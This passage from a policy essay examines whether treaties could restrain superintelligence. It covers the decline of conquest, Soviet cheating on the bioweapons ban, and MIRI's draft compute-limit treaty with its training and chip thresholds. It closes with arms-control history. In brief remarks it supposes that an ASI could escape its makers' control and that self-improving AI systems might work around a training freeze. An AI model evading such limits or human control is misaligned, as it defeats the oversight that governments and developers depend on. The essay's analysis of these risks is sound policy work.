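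Hathaway and Shapiro base their case on counts of conquests. According to a review on the history site Bunk, they found an average of one conquest every ten months from 1816 to 1928, and one every four years over the past seven decades. The risk to each state has fallen even further, because there are many more states now. In Gulf News' *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, they put a state's chance of suffering a conquest in an average year at 1.33% before the pact and 0.17% in the later period, or about once in 75 years and once in 590 years.

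Conquest continued for two decades after 1928 and became rare only after the Second World War, which is a problem for their argument. They reply that nearly all of those conquests were later undone. In 1945 the victors restored land taken since 1928, not just since the war began in 1939, which suggests that the pact marked the point after which conquest no longer gave valid title to land. This is their best evidence, but the Soviet Union is a large exception. It kept the Baltic states and eastern Poland because no one could make it give them back.

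Critics also dispute how conquests were counted and whether the pact caused their decline. The political scientist Dan Altman, as reported on the blog Duck of Minerva, pointed out that the data leave out failed attempts to seize territory. The fall in successful conquests may therefore partly mean that attackers lose more often, not that they attack less. An article on History News Network questions how Hathaway and Shapiro counted colonial expansion, and notes that the signatories did not think the pact covered their empires, where they went on using force. Boot (2017), in *When the Governments of the World Agreed to Banish War*, gives more credit to a revulsion against war that had been growing for centuries and rose sharply after 1945. Boot observes that by the end of their book, Hathaway and Shapiro themselves call the pact a "speed bump" and the Second World War "the stop sign".

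In ISSF's *Roundtable XXI 15*, a scholarly discussion of the book, the authors similarly concede that later institutions helped to reduce conquest, but maintain that the pact was a precondition for them. Nuclear weapons and American military power arrived at about the same time as those institutions, so counting conquests cannot separate their effects. Conquest probably did become rarer, and its illegality probably helped once powerful states had their own reasons to oppose it.

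Even if the whole effect came from law, it might not carry over to ASI. Conquered land loses much of its value if other states refuse to recognise the new border, because the conqueror then has trouble selling the land's resources, attracting investment or settling the dispute. A lead in ASI would be useful even if no other state recognised it.

Unlike the pact, the UN Charter created a Security Council with powers to respond. The Charter's recent record against great powers is poor. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, claimed self-defence and vetoed the Security Council's response. That October, 143 states voted in the General Assembly to condemn Russia's annexation of Ukrainian territory. Finland and Sweden gave up their military neutrality and joined NATO. Russia did not withdraw, though its reputation suffered badly.

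A count of conquests would miss the American strikes on Iran in 2026, because air and missile strikes take no territory. A preventive strike on an ASI project would probably look much more like those strikes than like the invasion of Ukraine, so the decline of conquest is weak evidence that states would refrain from launching one.

### A promise broken in secret

Reputation can restrain a government from breaking a treaty only if others would find out. The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975 and was the model for the UGPT's companion ban, had no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three states that looked after the treaty's official documents, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history and expanded it after signing. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that supposedly did civilian research.

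In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States concluded that the outbreak had started at a weapons facility, but it could not prove this, and the Soviet government kept denying it for more than a decade. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

The outcome was different when other states could see the breach. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty limiting missile defences did not allow one. American satellites photographed it. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes Washington's message that it would be "impossible to conclude any future agreements" on strategic weapons until Moscow corrected the violation. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to pull the radar down. This is close to what Guzman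 would expect, because Moscow wanted further treaties, its reputation affected whether it could have them, and other states could see the radar.

The Soviet biological weapons programme also shows that a sincere promise can fail to reassure a rival. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that Soviet scientists had not believed President Nixon's 1969 announcement that America was ending its own programme. They assumed that the Americans were hiding it better, but the United States had in fact stopped. Signing the UGPT might also fail to reassure a government that suspected a rival of secretly training an ASI for war in a commercial data centre.

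Carayannis and Draper are more optimistic about these treaties. They count 183 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention and 193 to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and describe infractions between states as rare. Downs and colleagues would point out that most of those parties never wanted biological weapons. The Soviet Union, one of the two most powerful states that did, cheated on an enormous scale.

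### A treaty that the armed states avoid

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a good test of whether a majority of states can shame a powerful minority. It forbids its parties to have, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. At a UN conference in 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. It took effect in January 2021 and now has more than 70 parties. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member.

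The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons because they wanted nothing from the conference. They did so even though the weapons' strong stigma and the large majority in favour of the treaty might seem to create good conditions for social pressure. Britain and France could not easily have stayed away in 1949, because they wanted the other parts of the Geneva Conventions, so they had to sit through other delegations' criticism. On the day the 2017 treaty was adopted, Britain, France and the United States jointly announced that they would never join.

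The treaty's supporters expect the stigma to work over decades, and it is too early to say they are wrong, but with ASI, states may not have decades to wait. The UGPT needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, so it too would probably bind only states that were not going to build a military ASI. To avoid this, its sponsors would have to offer the United States and China something they want and can get only by taking part. A credible assurance that the other side is not about to attack might be enough, but a promise alone would not make that assurance credible.

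### What another promise would add

Since the Charter already forbids nearly everything the UGPT would forbid, Carayannis and Draper defend the new treaty largely as a symbol. They argue that peacekeepers would learn they were serving global peace, not only their own governments or the UN, which might make them braver and more careful to obey the laws of war. Military academies would gradually teach less about fighting and more about negotiation. The treaty would also group the existing agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under one heading, much as the International Bill of Human Rights does for several human rights documents.

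They also expect governments to compete for the credit, because a major state that sponsored the treaty would quickly gain prestige and states that opposed it would attract blame. The Soviet-American race to ratify the Geneva Conventions is some evidence for this. But the Soviet Union won its prestige in Geneva by demanding protections for rebels that it had no intention of granting at home. A government could likewise sponsor a peace treaty for the credit while its companies went on building an ASI that the treaty did not forbid.

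Finally, they argue that the treaty need not work all at once, because only a minority of states are at war at any time and a modest, gradual improvement is a reasonable aim. This argument is fair for ordinary wars, where a small shift in expectations could save many lives over a century, but it is much less reassuring about ASI, where one failure could be irreversible.

They think the treaty would be especially useful in Kashmir, where a conflict between India and Pakistan could turn nuclear. But both countries were already bound by the UN Charter when they exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025. They also say that North Korea would only isolate itself further by rejecting the treaty. Guzman's theory implies instead that rejecting it would do North Korea little further harm, because its reputation is already so poor.

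A new treaty could add more if it settled points that nobody could have foreseen in 1945. It could specify whether sabotaging a rival's training run counts as an armed attack, or what evidence a government must produce before it claims self-defence against an ASI. Rational institutionalists think treaties are useful for creating shared expectations of this kind. The UGPT leaves such questions to the UN, where the old disagreements about self-defence would resume.

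### Reputation against a decisive prize

Among theories that assume selfish states, Guzman's gives reputation the most weight, but even Guzman does not expect reputation to keep states compliant when the stakes are very high. The main example is when breaking a treaty would serve important security interests. Otherwise, reputation works by "putting a thumb on the scale in favor of compliance", as Thompson quotes Guzman. Thompson is more hopeful about punishment by other states, but that depends on whether they can hurt the violator.

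A government that expected an ASI to put it beyond its rivals' reach would also care less about its reputation, because it would expect to need their trust less. A government that expected a rival to dominate it permanently would likewise have little reason to protect its reputation. Germany and Japan come closest to a historical precedent. Both renounced war in 1928, then went to war anyway after coming to believe it would bring them lasting regional dominance.

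Constructivists could answer that this argument treats a government as a single calculating mind. Decisions pass through ministers, lawyers, officers and engineers, some of whom would refuse to take part in an illegal attack or would leak the plan. That is possible, and it is a reason to write the rule down. A written rule would help least in a closed state where refusal is dangerous, or when a handful of people make the decision in a few days.

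Concern for reputation is more likely to restrain states early on, while nobody knows whether an ASI is near or whether its makers could control it. A government that broke a peace treaty then would certainly lose other states' trust in return for an uncertain gain, so the treaty might persuade a hesitant government to hold back. It is unlikely to do so once a government is convinced that the gain is real and within reach, which is when the world would most need the treaty to hold.

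## Banning the development of superintelligence by limiting computing power

A ban on building ASI would aim to stop every government well before that point. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, wrote the most detailed proposal. They released their draft agreement in November 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. The draft has 15 articles, and they describe its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

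In the draft treaty's first article, each party promises not to develop or deploy ASI, to stop anyone in its territory from doing so, and not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". The last promise matters most in practice because nobody knows how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous. A developer could build an ASI by accident, and a ban on the finished system would come too late. If anyone exceeds the draft's limits without permission, the parties must assume the aim was to build ASI, whatever the developer says.

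### A coalition led by the United States and China

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, and at first they would be its only members. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that handles daily work. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

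An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was closer to a UN treaty. Its council has five permanent and ten elected members and decides most matters by majority. The two-member council would be quicker, and it reflects who leads in AI. But the other parties could only recommend amendments, so they would be accepting rules they could not change.

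Other countries would have a practical reason to join anyway. Parties could normally buy AI chips from one another but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. The coalition could also sanction a country that stayed out and tried to build an ASI, and the draft permits military action as a last resort.

### The limits on training and chips

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its answers. They measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, so Scher and colleagues use the amount of arithmetic as a proxy.

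The draft bans any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer must hand over the code, give access to the data and use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 need no permission.

The top limit is lower than what some developers were already using in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Those models would stay legal, partly because many of their developers had published them for anyone to download, and nobody could recall the copies. But the draft bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

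The draft also limits unregistered hardware, which it counts in H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. Within 120 days, each party must find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. It must also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners keep their chips and can still use them for permitted work. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have anything to register.

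### How long a banned run would take

The limits on training and on chips depend on each other, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 at 16-bit precision, and that training uses 40% of this capacity. Each chip then does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and a run at the top limit takes

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds on one chip.

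That is about 29,000 chip-days. Sixteen chips would need about five years and 1,000 chips about a month. The same calculation for all three limits gives:

| Size of run | Rule in the draft | Chip-days | On 16 chips | On 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need approval | 290 | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ceiling for further training of existing models | 2,900 | 6 months | 3 days |
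| 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling for new models | 29,000 | 5 years | 1 month |

Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that 16 chips would take two years to reach the top limit, because they assume that developers use 50% of the chips' capacity and 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. They call a two-year run on undeclared chips "somewhat impractical", which seems fair.

The limit on retraining existing models is weaker. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 unregistered chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. A small group could therefore download a powerful model and illegally retrain it without owning enough hardware to appear on any register. Scher and colleagues think training on this scale probably carries little risk, but they based that judgement on 2025 methods.

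### What better algorithms do to the limits

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A tenfold gain in efficiency moves every model up one row in the table. A model that once needed 10^24 FLOP, the top limit, then needs 10^23, so 1,000 chips can train it in three days instead of a month. A developer who stays just under the top limit can also get a model that used to take about 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that only about 30 models had used more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. After a hundredfold gain, a model that once needed 10^24 FLOP needs only 10^22. Sixteen unregistered chips could train it in 18 days, and the developer would not need permission.

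Estimates of how soon this could happen vary widely. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Ho and others, which found that the computation needed for a given ability fell about threefold a year in models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that estimate and two similar ones. But a month after releasing the draft, Scher analysed models from 2023 to 2025 and found much faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, and a best guess of about 20-fold for the following year (80% interval: 2 to 200). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold (80% interval: 2 to 50).

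A hundredfold gain would take a little over four years if gains were threefold a year, two years if they were tenfold and about 18 months if they were twentyfold. If Scher's later estimate is right, the draft's limits would become outdated several times faster than its commentary assumes.

These rates were measured while developers were free to look for improvements, and a ban on research would presumably lower them. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the size of the effect is hard to predict. Much of the gain may come from better training data. Existing models write some of that data and could continue to do so under the draft, which would still let people run them. On the other hand, some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In one experiment, switching from an older model design to the modern one cut the computing power needed by a factor of 6 at a very small scale and by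 a factor of 26 at a scale 30 times larger. If that pattern holds, a cap on large runs would also slow efficiency gains, and a small secret project would benefit less from known improvements. Epoch AI warns, however, that this evidence comes mainly from one paper, whose experiments were far smaller than the runs the draft would limit.

The technical body could lower the limits as methods improve, and its director could do so immediately in an emergency. An emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Scher and colleagues point out that the need for consensus protects the limits from pressure to relax them. It also makes them harder to tighten, which is a serious weakness because a fixed limit allows stronger AI each year as methods improve. A government that wanted stronger AI could veto each reduction and wait, without cheating or withdrawing.

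### Limits on research, and what stays legal

The draft restricts research because limits on training would not last otherwise. The restrictions cover research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across machines in different places, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would sort projects in these areas into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and banned research, which nobody may fund, teach, publish or otherwise help.

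Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that it is the only way to stop AI capabilities from rising under a fixed limit on computing power. They cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Under that law, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing machine-learning results would raise the same question about a much larger field, where about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences.

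Most current uses of AI would stay legal. People could keep using existing chatbots, and companies could keep making and selling chips under supervision. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and industrial automation, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general. The technical body could also allow training runs above the top limit for purposes it judged safe, such as self-driving cars.

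The line between applications and general-purpose models may be hard to draw. Drug discovery, for example, might benefit most from a better general-purpose scientific model, which the draft forbids. Officials would have to decide case by case, and every company with a promising method would have a reason to call it an application.

### The 2023 treaty and the 2025 statement

Before the MIRI draft, Miotti (2023) proposed the same top limit on training, 10^24 FLOP, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, with a regulated band starting at 10^21 FLOP. Miotti also wanted to ban human-level AI and ASI outright, however little computation they took. Member states would review the top limit at least once a year to account for rising efficiency, but the proposal does not specify how far they should lower it.

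Miotti's version is stricter in that it bans possessing and using models above the limit, as well as developing them. That would have affected few models in 2023, but it would now take away systems that many people use every day. In other respects it is looser. It does not restrict research, and it leaves an enforcement agency to later negotiations. It would come into force after only two countries had ratified it, even if neither was the United States or China. It also counts only operations at 32-bit precision, which could become a loophole because developers now train models with 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting operations in the format used, or their 16-bit equivalent if that is higher.

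A fixed limit loosens quickly as efficiency improves. Scher and colleagues chose the same limit that Miotti had chosen two years earlier. If efficiency tripled each year, their limit would already have allowed models that would have needed about nine times as much computation in 2023.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, invited people to sign its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. It sets no limits on computing power, does not define superintelligence in measurable terms, and does not say who would decide that the two conditions had been met. At one point its page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The early signatories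 included five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

Scher and colleagues present their draft as a description of what such a prohibition could look like in practice, though the two don't match exactly. The draft has no end date, and they suggest ending the halt once researchers have a several-year record of solving the problem of making AI do what people intend. The two governments on the council would make that decision, and the public would have no formal part in it.

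The statement is broad, which makes it easier to support than a treaty. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that 64% of people agreed with it in the organisers' polling and 5% supported the status quo. The pollsters do not seem to have asked about research bans or foreign inspectors in data centres, and support for those could well be lower.

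### Why the ban covers civilian ASI

Miotti would ban development for "civilian or military purposes", and Scher and colleagues would ban it "by any means". Their main reason is that the danger they fear, an ASI with the wrong goals, does not depend on who owns the system or what it is for. By contrast, the UGPT's companion convention would allow a civilian project to continue.

A ban on military ASI alone would also be harder to apply while a system was still in training. Inspectors can measure the size of a training run by counting operations, but they cannot tell from that count how the owner will use the model. If the limit applied to all training, they would not need to judge anyone's intentions. This is a considerable advantage for two rivals who distrust each other, because each would otherwise suspect the other's commercial laboratories of working for the military.

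The broader ban might also reduce the fear that could lead to a preventive strike. A government that knew its rival had no ASI project of any kind would have nothing to attack, but this only works if the government believes its information about the rival. The broader ban would also bring far more companies, researchers and ordinary business under the treaty, and some of those affected would lobby against it. A military-only ban would have fewer opponents because most companies would lose nothing.

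### Models that improve without large training runs

An existing model can get better at a task without a large new training run. Users can write better instructions or let it reason for longer before it answers, and developers can retrain it within the limits. The draft's limit on retraining applies to each "run", so inspectors would have to decide whether ten runs in a row, each just below 10^23 FLOP, count as one.

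Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their commentary that a research ban would need to cover better methods of running models, known as inference, but the article itself lists only training methods and chips. The technical body could add inference later. It would also test new models and watch for prompting techniques that make old ones much more capable.

Scher and colleagues' main reply is that governments should stop development early. If a model already exists that could do catastrophic harm or take over much of the work of AI research, limiting training is not enough. Governments would also have to control what people do with the model, which Scher and colleagues concede would be more invasive and might become impossible. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously need such controls.

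More capable models have appeared since, so that judgement needs another look. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute responded to a joint call by several heads of state for control of the most advanced models. Its *Statement* (Brakel, 2026) urged pressure on companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. If a treaty froze training but left systems capable of this running, many of them would work continuously on ways around the freeze. The draft would then need a section on inference, which nobody has yet written in comparable detail.

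### The benefits given up

A halt that lasted decades would have major drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list several, including the loss of useful AI that would otherwise be built, losses for industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead in AI. Some people would presumably die of diseases that a more capable model could have helped to cure. The permitted research on medical applications would prevent an unknown number of these deaths.

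They answer that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that regulators of nuclear power and other industries take strict precautions against far smaller risks. The argument is strong for anyone who accepts the 10% figure, but it is a summary of opinions, not a measurement. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, which means most respondents put the chance lower. A government that thought the risk was one in a thousand might still want precautions, but it would be less willing to give up decades of medical and economic progress.

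A shorter pause would be less burdensome, and Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt that it would be long enough. Some AI companies hope to solve the safety problem sooner by having AI do it. Scher and colleagues call relying on this plan "an irresponsible gamble", arguing that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it.

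Critics could also object that governments would gain new powers to watch researchers and control computers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they expect a worse outcome from a race in which perhaps one to ten people end up controlling an ASI. That comparison assumes that someone would otherwise build and control an ASI. If ASI were a long way off, the public would put up with the surveillance and lost benefits and get much less in return.

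### Waiting for the political will

Scher and colleagues say political will is missing because, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about ASI to halt development. MIRI answers that governments often lack the will for a policy until a sudden change, such as a frightening accident or a surge of public concern. That is true of some policies, but it gives little help in predicting whether or when such a change would lead governments to halt ASI development.

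In September 2026, world leaders at the UN called for action to rein in the race to superintelligence, which falls short of accepting a limit on training. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

In the meantime, Scher and colleagues suggest that the two governments begin with a joint declaration, then set up secure communication channels and tell each other about large training runs. The governments would then negotiate binding limits. Arms control has often developed this way, and the early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened.

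However, the delay would make the final agreement harder to write. Suppose the early steps took five years and efficiency rose only threefold a year. Negotiators would then have to set the top limit at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP to rule out models more capable than 10^24 FLOP could have produced at the start. Sixteen unregistered chips could reach that in about a week, so governments would also have to find and register much smaller clusters.

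## Which weapons states have agreed to limit, and how AI compares

States' past attempts to limit weapons give some idea of which kinds of AI they might agree to limit. Scharre and Lamberth surveyed these attempts in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A shorter version, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023), appeared in the *Texas National Security Review*.

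### Forty-four attempts at restraint

The survey's table, from Scharre's 2020 doctoral thesis, has 44 entries, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Most entries are treaties, but some are domestic laws or unspoken understandings between enemies. For each one, Scharre recorded whether the rule was legally binding, what kind of rule it was, what motivated it and whether it worked. A rule counts as a success only if it restrained what states built, deployed or used.

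The table lists 16 successes, 13 partial successes, six failures, six rules that were short-lived or later collapsed, and three ancient rules whose effect is unknown. It covers only weapons that somebody tried to limit, so the share of successes overstates how often weapons are limited. The machine gun, for example, does not appear. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception, and they set out to explain why some attempts succeed, not why attempts are rare. The entries also differ in scope. One covers all the treaties on long-range nuclear weapons from 1972 to New START, while land mines have two.

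### What made limits succeed

Scharre and Lamberth sort the factors into two groups. The first concerns whether states want a limit, which depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its horror. Their definition of horror includes needless suffering, indiscriminate killing and danger to political stability. Military value matters most. The great powers have agreed to give up chemical weapons but have kept their nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering.

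The second group concerns whether a limit can hold. States need a clear line between what they may and may not do, armed forces able to obey it, and a way to check whether others are obeying. It also helps if only a few states have to agree. The Cold War treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles had complicated rules but only two main parties, and they held while only those two mattered. The United States later left the missile defence treaty because of missiles in North Korea and Iran. The intermediate-range treaty broke down over Russian violations, after both sides had complained that it did not bind China.

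Fear of retaliation is present in both groups. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led the other to respond in kind. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter much less. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from deploying neutron bombs without any agreement.

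The survey builds on the work of two legal scholars. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) focuses mainly on the weapon itself and uses six criteria: effectiveness, novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether ordinary military medicine can treat its wounds, how far it disrupts the existing order, and notoriety. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) covers only bans and gives more attention to the agreement. Crootof considers the weapon's usefulness and the suffering it causes, but also whether the ban is narrow and clear, whether an earlier treaty exists, what the public thinks, and which states join and how many.

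Watts and Crootof both put effectiveness first, but they would judge a peace treaty differently. Watts observes that powerful states often try to restrain weapons that threaten their position and rarely succeed. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes the great powers will agree on ASI because they fear losing their lead. Under Crootof's criteria, a ban that most states ratify has not succeeded if the states that make the weapon stay out, as they could from the UGPT.

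### Gas and bombing in the same war

States failed to restrain their use of poison gas in the First World War, but succeeded the next time they were tested. In 1899 European powers banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released 170 tons of chlorine from 5,730 canisters that they opened by hand. Germany argued that this was legal because it had fired no projectiles. Britain and France protested, then used gas themselves, and by the end of the war the armies had fired 66 million gas shells.

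A 1925 treaty banned the use of gas in war but let states keep it, and many reserved the right to use it if an enemy used it first. The major powers entered the Second World War with large stocks of gas and hardly used them on the battlefield. Japan used gas against China, which had none. Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust but did not use it in battle against enemies who could retaliate with gas.

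Scharre and Lamberth think the main difference between the two world wars was that by 1939 everyone knew gas would not win a war. In 1915 nobody knew what it could do, all sides were desperate to end a deadlock, and Germany feared that France would get gas weapons first. Governments would be in much the same position with an ASI, guessing at its value and afraid that a rival would get it first.

Military value cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the same enemies bombed cities, which did not win the war quickly either. When war began in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, on the grounds that the older treaty protected only "undefended" cities. Poland could do little to retaliate, but Britain could bomb Germany in return, and for almost a year Hitler told his air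 force to attack only military targets in Britain.

British bombers were meanwhile attacking industry in German cities, but so inaccurately that they also hit much else. On 24 August 1940, several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, Hitler launched the Blitz, and both sides went on to bomb each other's civilians deliberately.

Schelling explained why the rule on gas was the stronger one. "No gas" is simple enough for two enemies to settle on without speaking, whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom, as "some bombing" did. A rule that depends on aim, distance or judgement can also be broken by accident. Commanders could keep gas in central stores, so a lost pilot could not start a gas war.

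### Submarines that could not obey the rules

The rules on submarines failed because crews could not follow them and survive. The rules let warships sink enemy warships without warning, but required them to warn merchant ships and see to the safety of their crews. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for prisoners. German submarines mostly obeyed the rules at first, in 1914. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on any submarine that was clearly chasing them.

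Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles in February 1915, and in May one of its submarines sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,000 people. American protests brought back some restraint, but Germany abandoned it in January 1917. Governments restated the rule in treaties of 1930 and 1936. In September 1939 Hitler ordered his submarines to obey it, but within weeks he was allowing exceptions. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

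Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked better. It would have been clearer, but other states refused when Russia proposed one in 1899 and again when Britain did in 1921–22. The rules that are easiest to keep may be hard to agree on when states really want the weapon.

### Lasers and land mines

Blinding lasers are the best example of a weapon banned before any military fielded it. By the early 1990s armies used lasers to find ranges and guide bombs, and engineers could see how to build one to blind soldiers permanently. Sweden, Switzerland and the Red Cross campaigned against such a weapon, comparing it to the gas that had blinded men in 1918. By early 1995 two models were on sale. The Pentagon cancelled its programme, and later that year states added a protocol banning blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty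 with separate protocols for different weapons. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists 110 ratifications by July 2024, and Scharre and Lamberth found that no military had fielded the weapon.

The protocol bans lasers designed "to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", whatever their power. This definition does not go out of date as lasers improve, whereas a limit on training computation has to keep changing. The ban also took very little away from armies, which may still use lasers for targeting and to dazzle people temporarily.

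Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic have offered the ban on blinding lasers as a model for autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015) disagrees in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. The difference in military value supports that view, because an army can do nearly everything it wants without blinding lasers but might lose to an opponent with autonomous weapons if it has none.

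States have tried both approaches with land mines. Under a 1980 protocol to the CCW, armies could use mines if they kept them away from civilians, for instance by fencing and marking minefields. Many armies ignored these rules, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. In 1997, states adopted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. States have since removed or destroyed over 53 million mines, and 164 had joined the ban by 2022, but not the United States, Russia or China. The ban has also weakened under threat of invasion. Ukraine suspended it on 17 July 2025, according to the Lieber Institute's *Weapons Law*.

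Scharre and Lamberth take this history as evidence for complete bans. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, instead uses the stricter mine rules of 1996 to argue that rules on use would do more than a ban to make autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war. Both positions are reasonable. The mine ban changed the conduct of most of the world, but the three most powerful armies would not accept it. A weaker rule that those three accepted might do more good in a war between them, if they kept it.

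### Three kinds of AI compared

The table applies the factors to autonomous weapons, AI systems that break into or damage computer networks, and ASI. "Good" means the factor makes a limit more likely to succeed. The ratings are the author's judgment. Lamberth and Scharre do not discuss superintelligence, and they might well rate the other two differently.

| Factor | Autonomous weapons | AI cyber weapons | Superintelligence |
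|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Poor: useful in many kinds of battle | Poor: useful in peace as well as war | Very poor: might decide a war alone |
| Horror or shared fear | Fair: many people object to machines choosing whom to kill | Poor: most attacks injure nobody directly | Good, if leaders believe it could escape control |
| Clear line | Fair: a ban on weapons with no human involved is simple, but many systems fall in between | Poor: the same tool finds flaws for attackers and defenders | Fair: a training limit is a clear number, but only a stand-in for the danger |
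| Ability to obey | Fair: a weapon may act in ways its operators did not expect | Poor: harmful code can spread beyond its target | Fair: governments can stop large projects, but a developer might create an ASI by accident |
| Number of states needed | Poor: many can build them | Very poor: many states, and criminals too | Good for now: chiefly the United States and China |
| Ability to check | Poor: the difference lies in software | Very poor: little is visible from outside | Fair: large data centres are hard to hide, small ones are not |

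AI cyber weapons least resemble the weapons that states have agreed to limit. Autonomous weapons are in the middle, which roughly agrees with Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*. Watts found that autonomous weapons shared some features with weapons that states had agreed to regulate and some with weapons that had resisted regulation. Watts judged that the features favoring resistance outweighed the others, largely because nobody yet knew how effective autonomous weapons would be, and thought a widely ratified treaty unlikely in the near future.

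On military value alone, a ban on ASI looks about as unlikely as the abolition of nuclear weapons, and for the same reason. If one state could use an ASI to disable another's weapons, no substitute would be nearly as good, and giving it up would mean trusting every rival to do the same.

Shared fear of losing control of an ASI could change this, because a government that came to doubt its control would see the ASI as both more dangerous and much less useful as a weapon. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, is terrible for the enemy, but its owner controls when it is launched.

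The other advantage is that few countries have the chips, money and engineers for the largest training runs. Scharre and Lamberth credit the success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 largely to a similar barrier, the difficulty of building nuclear weapons. Many people then expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades, but there are nine. Efforts to stop the spread of missiles and drones have been less successful because drones became easy to make. ASI could also become easier to build as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed, so the advantage may not last.

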